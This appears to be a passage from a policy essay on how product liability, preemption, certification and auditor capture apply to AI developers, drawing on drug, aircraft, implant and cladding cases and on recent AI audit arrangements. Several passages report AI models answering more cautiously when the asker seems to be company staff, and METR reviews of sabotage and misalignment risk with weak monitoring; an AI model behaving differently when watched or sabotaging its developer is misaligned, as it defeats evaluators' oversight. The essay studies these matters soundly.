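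Whether a manufacturer is free to change its label can decide a case by itself. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court barred failure-to-warn claims against makers of generic drugs because federal law requires them to copy the brand-name label. A patient's right to sue may therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name drug or the generic, even if the pills and warnings were identical.

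The tort scholar Geistfeld argues that one principle underlies these doctrines and the rules on compliance and violation. Courts ask whether a statute or regulation rests on a policy decision that bears on the tort claim. On this view, the FDA decided whether the catheter was safe enough to sell, but made no comparable decision about Lohr's pacemaker lead or about how clinicians should inject Phenergan. The principle is helpful, but the statute's wording still matters. Without the 1976 clause, Medtronic would have had a much harder case in *Riegel*.

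| Product | Did the government find it safe? | Could the company improve it without permission? | Does a statute displace state safety requirements? | Could the victim sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker lead | No, only equivalent to an older device | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Balloon catheter | Yes | No, if the change affected safety | Yes | Only over violations of federal rules |
| Phenergan | Yes | Yes, by strengthening the warning | No | Yes |
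| Frontier model after a voluntary test | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### AI devices and frontier models on the same scale

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) shortcut, so their makers are in the same position as Medtronic in *Lohr*. If software that screens chest scans misses a tumor, the patient can argue that its design was defective, and FDA clearance will normally be only part of the evidence. A company that took the same software through full premarket approval could expect the protection Medtronic got in *Riegel*.

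AI complicates that protection because its makers want to keep updating it. Since 2022, a statute has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a device, so the company can retrain the device within that plan without a new application. The catheter's maker had a strong case partly because it could not alter what the FDA had approved. If an approved plan lets a company choose among several ways to retrain its software, and the company picks one that makes the software worse, a patient could fairly argue that the FDA never required that choice. It is unclear how courts will treat such a claim.

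A general-purpose model that has been through CAISI's tests resembles the catheter even less than Lohr's pacemaker lead did. CAISI tests for selected national security risks and does not determine whether the whole model is safe. The developer can still add safeguards after the tests, and no statute gives the tests any effect on state law. NIST's ARIA template also bans implying government endorsement, a restriction similar to the FDA's warning to Medtronic.

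More testing would do little to change this. Even if CAISI spent 1,200 hours testing a model, the developer would still have no preemption clause to rely on and could not argue that the government had forbidden it to fix the problem. A developer would have a better argument if an agency with legal authority ordered it not to change a model during a review, and a flaw it wanted to fix then hurt someone. SAFETY Act certification is different because Congress attached a legal presumption to it, but that presumption applies only after an act of terrorism.

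### Why victims rarely recover from the examiner

A victim might instead sue the government for approving a dangerous product. The leading case against such claims is *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court considered two fires. One broke out in July 1973 in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots landed the plane, but 124 of the 135 people on board died, mostly from smoke. Regulations required the lavatory's waste bin to be able to contain a fire. The airline and the families said that it could not, and that federal inspectors should have noticed this before certifying the design in 1958.

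The other fire killed four people on an air taxi near Las Vegas in 1968. A company had installed a gasoline-burning cabin heater in the plane, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the change. John Dowdle had relied partly on that certificate when he bought the plane.

The Court unanimously held that the discretionary-function exception barred both sets of claims. The FAA had fewer than 400 engineers and could not check every part of every aircraft, so it left the inspections and tests to manufacturers and spot-checked their work. Choosing that system meant balancing safety against limited staff, and the Court did not want judges to second-guess the choice through tort suits. The exception also covered the inspectors' spot checks. The manufacturer still had the duty to make the aircraft comply with safety rules.

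Four years later, the Court set a limit in *Berkovitz*, the polio vaccine case. The family challenged the release of the particular batch as well as the missing test data. The Court let the claim about the batch proceed too, because the family alleged that the agency had a policy of testing every batch and blocking any that failed, which left officials no discretion to release one that failed.

The exception still gives the government strong protection after *Berkovitz*. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), the Fourth Circuit applied it to an FAA inspector's certification of an individual aircraft. For AI, a mandatory testing law could expose the government to more claims than the voluntary agreements do. If Congress required ten specified tests before every release and an official signed off after nine, a victim could rely on *Berkovitz*.

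Europe often uses private certifiers, which do not have a government's immunity. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified the quality system of a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, but had to act on warning signs. It left their liability to patients largely to national law. German courts rejected a patient's claim, while a French appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021. An approved body that certifies AI systems in Europe might therefore share the cost of a failure, depending on the country.

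### When the jury puts most of the blame on the tester

The government's immunity can also reduce what the developer pays. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions to a hospital technician, and a patient dies. The family sues only the developer, and the damages come to $10 million, with $4 million for economic losses, such as lost earnings, and $6 million for losses without a price, such as companionship. The jury decides that a government tester overlooked an obvious fault and assigns the tester 60 percent of the blame and the developer 40 percent. The discretionary-function exception protects the tester.

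| Rule in the state | Developer pays | Family goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Several-only liability: each defendant pays its own share | $4 million | $6 million |
| Joint liability: the family can collect everything from any defendant at fault | $10 million | Nothing |
| Joint liability only for a defendant more than 50 percent at fault | $4 million | $6 million |
| Joint liability for economic losses only | $6.4 million | $3.6 million |
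| Several-only liability, but the jury may not assign fault to an immune party | $10 million | Nothing |

In the fourth case, the developer owes all $4 million of the economic loss and 40 percent of the other $6 million, which is $2.4 million. California divides damages this way, and its Supreme Court has let juries count the fault of an immune employer. A developer there would still have to persuade the judge that a government tester should be included in the calculation, for instance because the tester owed the patient a duty of care. A developer that pays the full $10 million probably cannot recover the tester's share from the government, because the exception would block that claim too.

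Under the several-only rule in the table, each percentage point of fault that the developer shifts to the tester saves it $100,000, which gives it a reason to blame the tester at trial. The tester is not a party and might not send anyone to defend its work, so the family's lawyers would have to do it. They would have a good argument that a tester with no power to block the release deserves much less than 60 percent of the fault. A jury would probably agree, unless the tester had told the developer that a dangerous model was safe.

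### Conformity and compliance in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, certification mainly settles whether a company has satisfied regulators. Under Article 40, a high-risk AI system that follows an official European standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies assess most of these systems themselves, but some need an outside body's approval. Developers of general-purpose models can also get the presumption by following a European standard. Until one exists, they may use a code of practice to show compliance, but doing so doesn't give them the presumption.

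The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2, 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems were also due to take effect that day, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

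None of this stops an injured person from suing. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims do not have to prove carelessness. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. As of December 5, a developer still had a few days to release a model under the old rules, though a later substantial change to the model could bring it under the new ones.

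The directive's compliance defense protects a company only if it proves that obeying a legal requirement caused the defect. If a law required every chatbot to answer questions about poisoning with a fixed sentence, and that sentence was wrong, the developer could use the defense. Meeting every applicable standard would not be enough if the chatbot gave bad advice of its own. The reasoning is close to *Boyle*, where the manufacturer could not build a hatch that opened both outward, as the government's contract required, and inward, as the plaintiff said it should.

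As in the United States, breaking safety rules hurts a company in court more than following them helps. A court must presume that a product was defective if it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. The court may also consider safety requirements in general in deciding whether a product was defective, so compliance still has some value as evidence. A company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and a clean result from an expert government tester might support that argument. Member states may remove this defense in some circumstances.

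The 60–40 example also comes out differently under the directive. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a company's liability to the victim, so a European developer would owe the family compensation for all the harm the directive covers. The developer could try to recover some of that money from the tester under national law. The directive mainly compensates individuals for injury, property damage and lost data, so a business that lost money would need another kind of claim. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability, which leaves negligence claims to each country's law.

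Britain kept its version of the 1985 rules, which includes a similar defense for defects caused by complying with legal requirements. It is uncertain whether those rules treat software on its own as a product, so someone harmed by a chatbot in Britain may have to prove negligence.

### What the state frontier laws say about liability

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives compliant developers no defense against tort claims. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not let members of the public sue for damages over one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on state enforcement and states that it creates no private right to sue over a violation. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and appears to follow the same pattern,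 with annual independent audits added from 2028.

These laws can still affect a private lawsuit. SB 53 lets the state penalize a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. If a developer promised to test every new version for a certain danger and then skipped the test, a victim could cite the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

The victim would have more trouble arguing that the violation automatically made the developer negligent, because the accident has to be of the type the law was designed to prevent. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, and the sixty deaths in the chlorine example would exceed its threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured. But it covers only certain kinds of model behavior, such as expert help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or escape from the developer's control, and dismissing a pressure alarm is probably not one of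 them.

### Offers of protection for certification or disclosure

Several bills would have given developers more protection in court. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have raised the certificate as a defense. A later version reduced this defense to a presumption that the developer had used reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut.

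The change matters a lot to victims because a complete defense would defeat their claim however strong their evidence, while a presumption would let them present that evidence to a jury, though they would start at a disadvantage. Supporters of such bills argue that developers need a reason to volunteer for scrutiny, and that juries in fifty states could otherwise set inconsistent standards after the fact. This argument is reasonable if the certifier examines the danger that later causes harm, but much weaker if, for example, the certificate covers cyberattacks and the lawsuit is about a suicide.

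The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity from civil suits over errors made by AI tools that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing how the model was trained and tested and how it is meant to behave, and keep them up to date, but it would not have to pass any test. It would lose the immunity for fraud or for reckless or willful misconduct, but not for ordinary carelessness.

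Suppose a developer disclosed that its tool misses 3 percent of fractures, when a cheap improvement would have cut this to 1 percent. A patient with a missed fracture could sue the doctor but not the developer. The disclosure would have some value, because the doctor would know to be careful. But the doctor could not have improved the model, and so would be roughly like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone.

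In 2026, an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer that met these conditions could have owed more for injuring ten people than for injuring a thousand. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Illinois enacted SB 315 instead.

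By contrast, a House Democrat circulated a draft in October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### The Senate draft and the meaning of "requirement"

The most important proposal is a Senate bill whose text nobody had published by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear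 or biological weapons.

Negotiators call the federal obligation a "duty of care", the same phrase courts use in negligence cases, but the two may work differently. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a power for the commerce secretary to request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. That would make developers answer to an official, but would not necessarily let a victim sue.

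The part about state laws could matter more to victims than the duty itself. In *Riegel*, the Court held that a reference to a state's "requirements" normally includes the duties that judges enforce in tort cases. If the Senate used that word without an exception, a bill that seemed to be aimed at SB 53 and the RAISE Act could also bar negligence suits over the same risks. Congress avoided this problem in 1997, when it displaced some state rules on over-the-counter medicines but added a sentence preserving product liability claims.

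If the bill had no such sentence, victims could rely on the exception for parallel claims. They would argue that state negligence law and the federal duty both require reasonable steps to prevent a catastrophe, so a state verdict would add no new requirement to federal law. The developer would respond that the commerce secretary had reviewed and accepted its proof. This defense would be fairly strong if the statute required a formal finding that the model was safe, as premarket approval does. It would be weak if the secretary had merely chosen not to block the release, because officials can allow a release without deciding anything about the danger that later hurt someone.

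Congress may not settle this soon. In September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had raised concerns about the bill. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said it could not take up the bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A separate House draft would displace state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Temporary preemption raises the same question about tort claims and adds another difficulty, because a model released during those years could injure someone after they end.

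## How certifiers come to depend on the companies they certify

A law that rewards certification, as California's SB 813 would have, assumes that certifiers will look hard for faults and reject bad models, but certifiers often have reasons not to. Capture occurs when an examiner comes to serve the interests of those it examines. It usually happens as the examiner's staff learn which findings lose them business, access or friends, and it seldom involves bribery.

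### Routes to capture

Money is the most familiar source of dependence. A certifier paid by the company it examines risks losing future income whenever it reports bad news. The problem is worse if the company also chooses its certifier, because it can choose a lenient one, and worse still if it can leave a strict certifier for a more lenient competitor. Payment does less damage when the company has no other reviewer to turn to. Drug makers pay the FDA large fees to review their applications, but a company whose drug the FDA rejects cannot get it onto the American market by hiring another reviewer.

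An examiner can also depend on a company without taking its money. A company that controls access decides which documents, products and people the examiner sees, and whether the examiner may come back next year. The company may also employ most of the people who understand the product, so the examiner has to borrow those experts, hire them away or trust what they say. The examiner's own staff may hope to join the company at a higher salary.

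### The Boeing 737 MAX

U.S. law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own staff, and the agency relies heavily on their expertise. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of a House Transportation Committee investigation, states that about 1,500 Boeing employees took part in the delegation program and that an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. Boeing selected, paid and managed these employees. In a 2016 company survey of those who acted for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure.

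Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, with larger engines that sat further forward than on earlier 737s. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which airlines dislike paying for. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing engineer with authority to act for the FAA agreed.

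MCAS was originally meant for rare maneuvers at high speed. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. MCAS took its readings from a single sensor on the plane's nose. The FAA group responsible for pilot training still believed that MCAS worked only at high speed, and agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, discovered the change while using a simulator and messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The training group did not learn of the change until after the first crash. Other Boeing employees had told a separate FAA group, which was judging whether the plane was airworthy, but the two groups apparently did not share the information.

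In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight led MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, to force the nose down repeatedly, and the crash killed 189 people. Within weeks, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China and many other countries grounded the plane before the FAA did.

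Certification therefore delayed discovery, but it did little to reduce Boeing's legal liability. In 2021, Boeing accepted responsibility for compensating the families of the Ethiopian Airlines passengers, who gave up their claims for punitive damages in return. Most of the families have settled. In November 2025, the first jury to set compensation awarded one family $28.45 million. Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where a judge let the case go ahead partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

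The criminal case has not led to a conviction. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA's training group. Boeing avoided a trial by agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion. Most of the money went to airlines, $500 million went to the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a fine. A jury acquitted Forkner in 2022. After a panel blew off a MAX in mid-flight in 2024, prosecutors said that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms of the plea. The department then accepted a new agreement worth $1.1 billion that did not require a conviction. In November 2025, the judge dismissed the charge while doubting that this served the public interest. The victims' families asked an appeals court to revive the case.

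Prosecutors could charge Boeing with this crime only because there was a regulator to deceive. Certification therefore increased Boeing's legal exposure, although the fine was small for a company of its size.

### PIP and the announced inspections

The French company PIP, which secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, chose and paid its own certifier. European rules let medical device makers hire an approved certifier from any member state. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland of Germany in 1997 and began using the industrial silicone around 2001.

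TÜV's inspectors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. They announced every visit, and employees later described hiding the unapproved gel beforehand. The inspectors never tested an implant. French officials uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures and the regulator received a tip. By then, perhaps 400,000 women around the world had PIP implants. In 2000, an American inspector had found serious manufacturing faults at the plant in a single visit, though in a different type of implant, filled with salt water.

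TÜV argued, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. TÜV also pointed out that it had certified PIP's design documents and quality system and had never promised to examine each implant. But a woman choosing an implant saw only the European safety mark, and the certificate let PIP keep using that mark for about nine years after it switched gels.

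The certificate gave PIP no legal protection, but the company went into liquidation in 2010 with little insurance, so the women had to look for someone else to sue. A commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to compensate them in 2013. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest court revived the claims in 2018. The Paris appeals court's 2021 finding of negligence covered only women who had received their implants from September 2006 onward. Much of the French argument concerned PIP's purchasing records. PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it was selling, and an auditor who compared the two figures could have noticed.

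In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers must act on warning signs but have no general duty to examine a manufacturer's records. That standard is hard on victims, because a certifier that never examines them will see few warning signs. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim later that year, but in 2020 it held, in a case brought by a health insurer, that a certifier could in principle owe patients compensation. The prospect of paying gives certifiers a reason to look harder, but a weak one if it takes more than ten years to establish who owes what.

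### Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London on June 14, 2017, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through plastic-cored cladding panels made by Arconic. Much of the insulation behind the panels came from Celotex. Documents from respected British bodies helped both companies sell these products. The public inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation, and criticized the bodies that tested and certified the products.

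Arconic sold its panel in two forms, one riveted flat to the wall and the other folded into a shallow box called a cassette, which was the form used on Grenfell Tower. Arconic's tests in the mid-2000s showed that the cassette burned far more fiercely, but the company did not give those results to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private organization that certifies building products for a fee. The BBA's 2008 certificate gave readers the impression that the panel met the usual British fire standard in either form. When Arconic failed to answer later requests for information, the BBA left the certificate in place.

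Celotex needed to pass a large-scale fire test to sell its insulation for tall buildings. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory privatized in 1997, ran the test in early 2014, and the insulation failed. Celotex added fire-resistant boards to the test wall for a second test that May, and the system passed. Neither BRE's report nor Celotex's marketing mentioned the boards. The inquiry found that BRE had been complicit.

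The inquiry traced the BBA's failures to a conflict between attracting customers and examining their products rigorously. Manufacturers paid for the certificates and could withhold evidence without losing them. UKAS, which accredits British certifiers and laboratories, was supposed to catch such problems, but according to the inquiry it relied too much on the candor of the bodies it assessed. The government had commissioned a test in 2001 in which panels with a similar core burned violently, but it kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules.

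The certificates delayed discovery, since both products stayed on sale until the fire. The makers still had to pay. In 2023, Arconic, Celotex and other companies and public bodies agreed to a settlement with some 900 survivors, residents and bereaved relatives, reportedly worth about £150 million. It is hard to tell whether the certificates lowered that sum, but they helped to spread the blame, because the architect, the builders and the council's building inspectors could all say they had relied on someone else's judgment. When the inquiry reported, seven years after the fire, nobody had been charged over the deaths.

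### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

These disasters are known because certification failed, so they cannot show how often certifiers who depend on their clients do honest work, or whether paying them differently would have helped. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this directly in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

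Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid all the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover a proper audit. Engineers repeated a sample of the measurements soon afterward without warning the auditors, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

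Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors invented them. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more honestly when the central fund was paying. This is good evidence that the old system made them dishonest, and that reporting did not improve simply because the experiment attracted better people.

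The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation among plants. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop. Gujarat's regulator could shut plants down, and honest reports might have achieved much less without that threat.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A developer that paid into a central fund but still picked its own auditor might get results closer to the old system. AI audits are also harder to reproduce than measurements of dust in a chimney, where a second engineer with the same equipment should get nearly the same reading. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes how researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models identical tasks while varying who appeared to be asking.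 The models tended to answer more cautiously when the request appeared to come from an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but they mean that two honest auditors could get different results from the same model.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would set up something close to Gujarat's old system. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company first monitors its own models for dangerous abilities and for unintended break-ins to other systems. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses it again. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems in them.

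The company chooses its auditor and presumably pays it. It can choose almost anyone. As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could comply by hiring the firm that designed its controls, or by agreeing on a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the Accord does leave these terms undefined. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Superficial audits have the advantage of being cheaper if buyers cannot tell them from thorough ones.

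The deadlines the White House announced on December 3 do not settle these questions. Stan reports that the companies must hire an auditor by December 31 but have no deadline for finishing an audit. By January 31, 2027, the companies must have minimum standards for their internal controls. They need only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the "critical areas" the controls should monitor remain undefined. He also reports that the government's task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The administration would then hear about the audits largely from an organization that represents the audited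 companies. CAISI is in a similar position, since it both tests developers and serves as their main contact in government.

Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the board committee. The public and the government have no stated right to see the findings, and nobody has the power to punish a company for bad ones. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". The Accord mentions that its terms might one day become law. Illinois will go further in 2028, when it starts requiring annual independent audits of large developers.

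The Accord could still make developers more accountable, in a way that its signers may not have intended. Boeing's shareholders got past the first stage of their lawsuit because the board had no committee for aircraft safety. A director who sits on an AI safety committee and receives a damning audit will find it hard to claim ignorance later, either to shareholders or to an injured person's lawyers. A company might anticipate this and ask its auditor for an oral briefing, or have its lawyers commission the audit so that it can claim the results are confidential legal advice. If a company advertised an audit that never took place, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deception, as it pursued Evolv.

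### Evaluators inside the company

Two developers have gone beyond the Accord. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about as much access as a company's own risk staff and the right to publish their findings. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

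OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each agrees on a scope with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using four assessors makes it harder for OpenAI to capture all of them, provided their scopes overlap enough for one to notice what another has missed. Goodfire has an unusual conflict of interest, because Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, has invested in it.

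Embedding auditors in a company solves part of the access problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need to talk to people, and that an auditor with a million documents may get no further than one with none. But Chiodo also worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks make friends there, and then find it difficult to criticize the company. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

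Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks is less reassuring than it sounds. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. He found that its staff were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. Unlike METR's six people, those examiners had a public salary, a legal right to be in the building, and an agency that could order a bank to change its conduct.

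Certifiers have some financial independence. METR has traditionally declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models. In August, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could lose a developer's cooperation without laying anyone off. But money cannot replace access, because only Anthropic can let METR examine Anthropic's internal operations.

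### What a company may black out

The companies have reasonable grounds for some redactions. A report might disclose a trade secret or reveal how to get around a safeguard, and a company that lets outsiders publish its lawyers' advice may lose the right to keep that advice out of court. According to Krywko, Amodei's plan lets Anthropic remove security-sensitive, proprietary or legally privileged material, but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. Edwards expects these decisions to be commercial and political in practice. An embarrassing failure rate, for example, could also be proprietary information.

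Earlier arrangements gave the developers more control. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it reported outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what was relevant. When METR evaluated GPT-5 that year, OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. Sato, a member of METR's staff, listed what METR had redacted, including details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight.

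For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version. METR learned a great deal this way, but each company could have kept its most damaging non-public information out of the public version.

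METR's partial remedy is to evaluate the redactions too. Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) describes the general nature of the passages Anthropic removed and states whether the evaluators agreed with its stated reasons. Readers still cannot see the missing text, but they learn whether an outsider who has seen it thinks the company is hiding something important. This works only if readers trust METR and the company has let METR see everything.

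### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best evidence that an evaluator can still criticize a company it depends on is METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced the new access. The review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

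The review also showed the value of access. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The BBA never saw Arconic's worst test results, so for nine years it relied on evidence that was too favorable.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple theory of capture. METR depended on Anthropic for its evidence, had just received an unusual privilege from it, and published the criticism a few weeks before the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic let METR publish the review and probably expected some criticism, since it had handed over the unflattering examples.

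But the review is one case, and METR's overall verdict agreed with Anthropic's. No release depended on the outcome. Criticizing a company's reasoning while accepting its conclusion is much easier than telling it to withdraw a product that earns billions of dollars. METR also probably did most of the work before its staff had spent much time inside Anthropic, so the review is weak evidence of whether they will still be as blunt after a year there.

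In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It has gained far more access since then, but no new powers. If METR finds Anthropic's report inadequate, Anthropic can still leave its safeguards unchanged, whereas a plant in Gujarat could lose its permission to operate after a bad audit.

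## What liability shields and government testing do to spending on safety

After an evaluator criticizes a developer's safeguards, the developer's decision to pay for better ones depends partly on how much it expects accidents to cost it. A liability shield lowers this expected cost, and a government test can also lower it by making an accident less likely. Economic theory suggests that a developer may respond to either by spending less on safety.

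### How much care liability buys

The standard model comes from Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the next year. A company chooses how much to spend on preventing accidents, and it wants to minimize that spending plus the damages it expects to pay. For an AI developer, the total is

x + s·H·p(x)

where x is safety spending, H is the harm an accident would do, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and s is the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay. A shield lowers s, and so does anything else that makes victims less likely to collect, such as secret evidence or a jury that blames a government tester.

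Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, and a developer that spent nothing on safety would have a 2 percent chance of causing one. Each $1 million it spends on safety removes about 2 percent of the remaining risk. With H and x in millions of dollars, H is 10,000 and p(x) is 0.02·e^(−x/50).

If the developer pays for all the harm, its expected damages start at $200 million, and its first $1 million of safety spending reduces them by about $4 million. Each further million reduces them by less, because less risk remains. The developer stops spending more on safety when expected damages have fallen to $50 million, since another million would then reduce them by only about $1 million.

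| Share of harm the developer pays | Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $69 million | 0.5% | $50 million |
| 50% | $35 million | 1% | $100 million |
| 25% | Nothing | 2% | $200 million |

A developer that pays for a quarter of the harm faces expected damages of $50 million if it spends nothing on safety. Spending the first $1 million would reduce those damages by less than $1 million, so it spends nothing. Compared with full liability, it spends $69 million less on safety, and the expected harm is $150 million higher. Reducing its share below a quarter would leave victims with less compensation but would not make an accident more likely, because the developer already spends nothing on safety.

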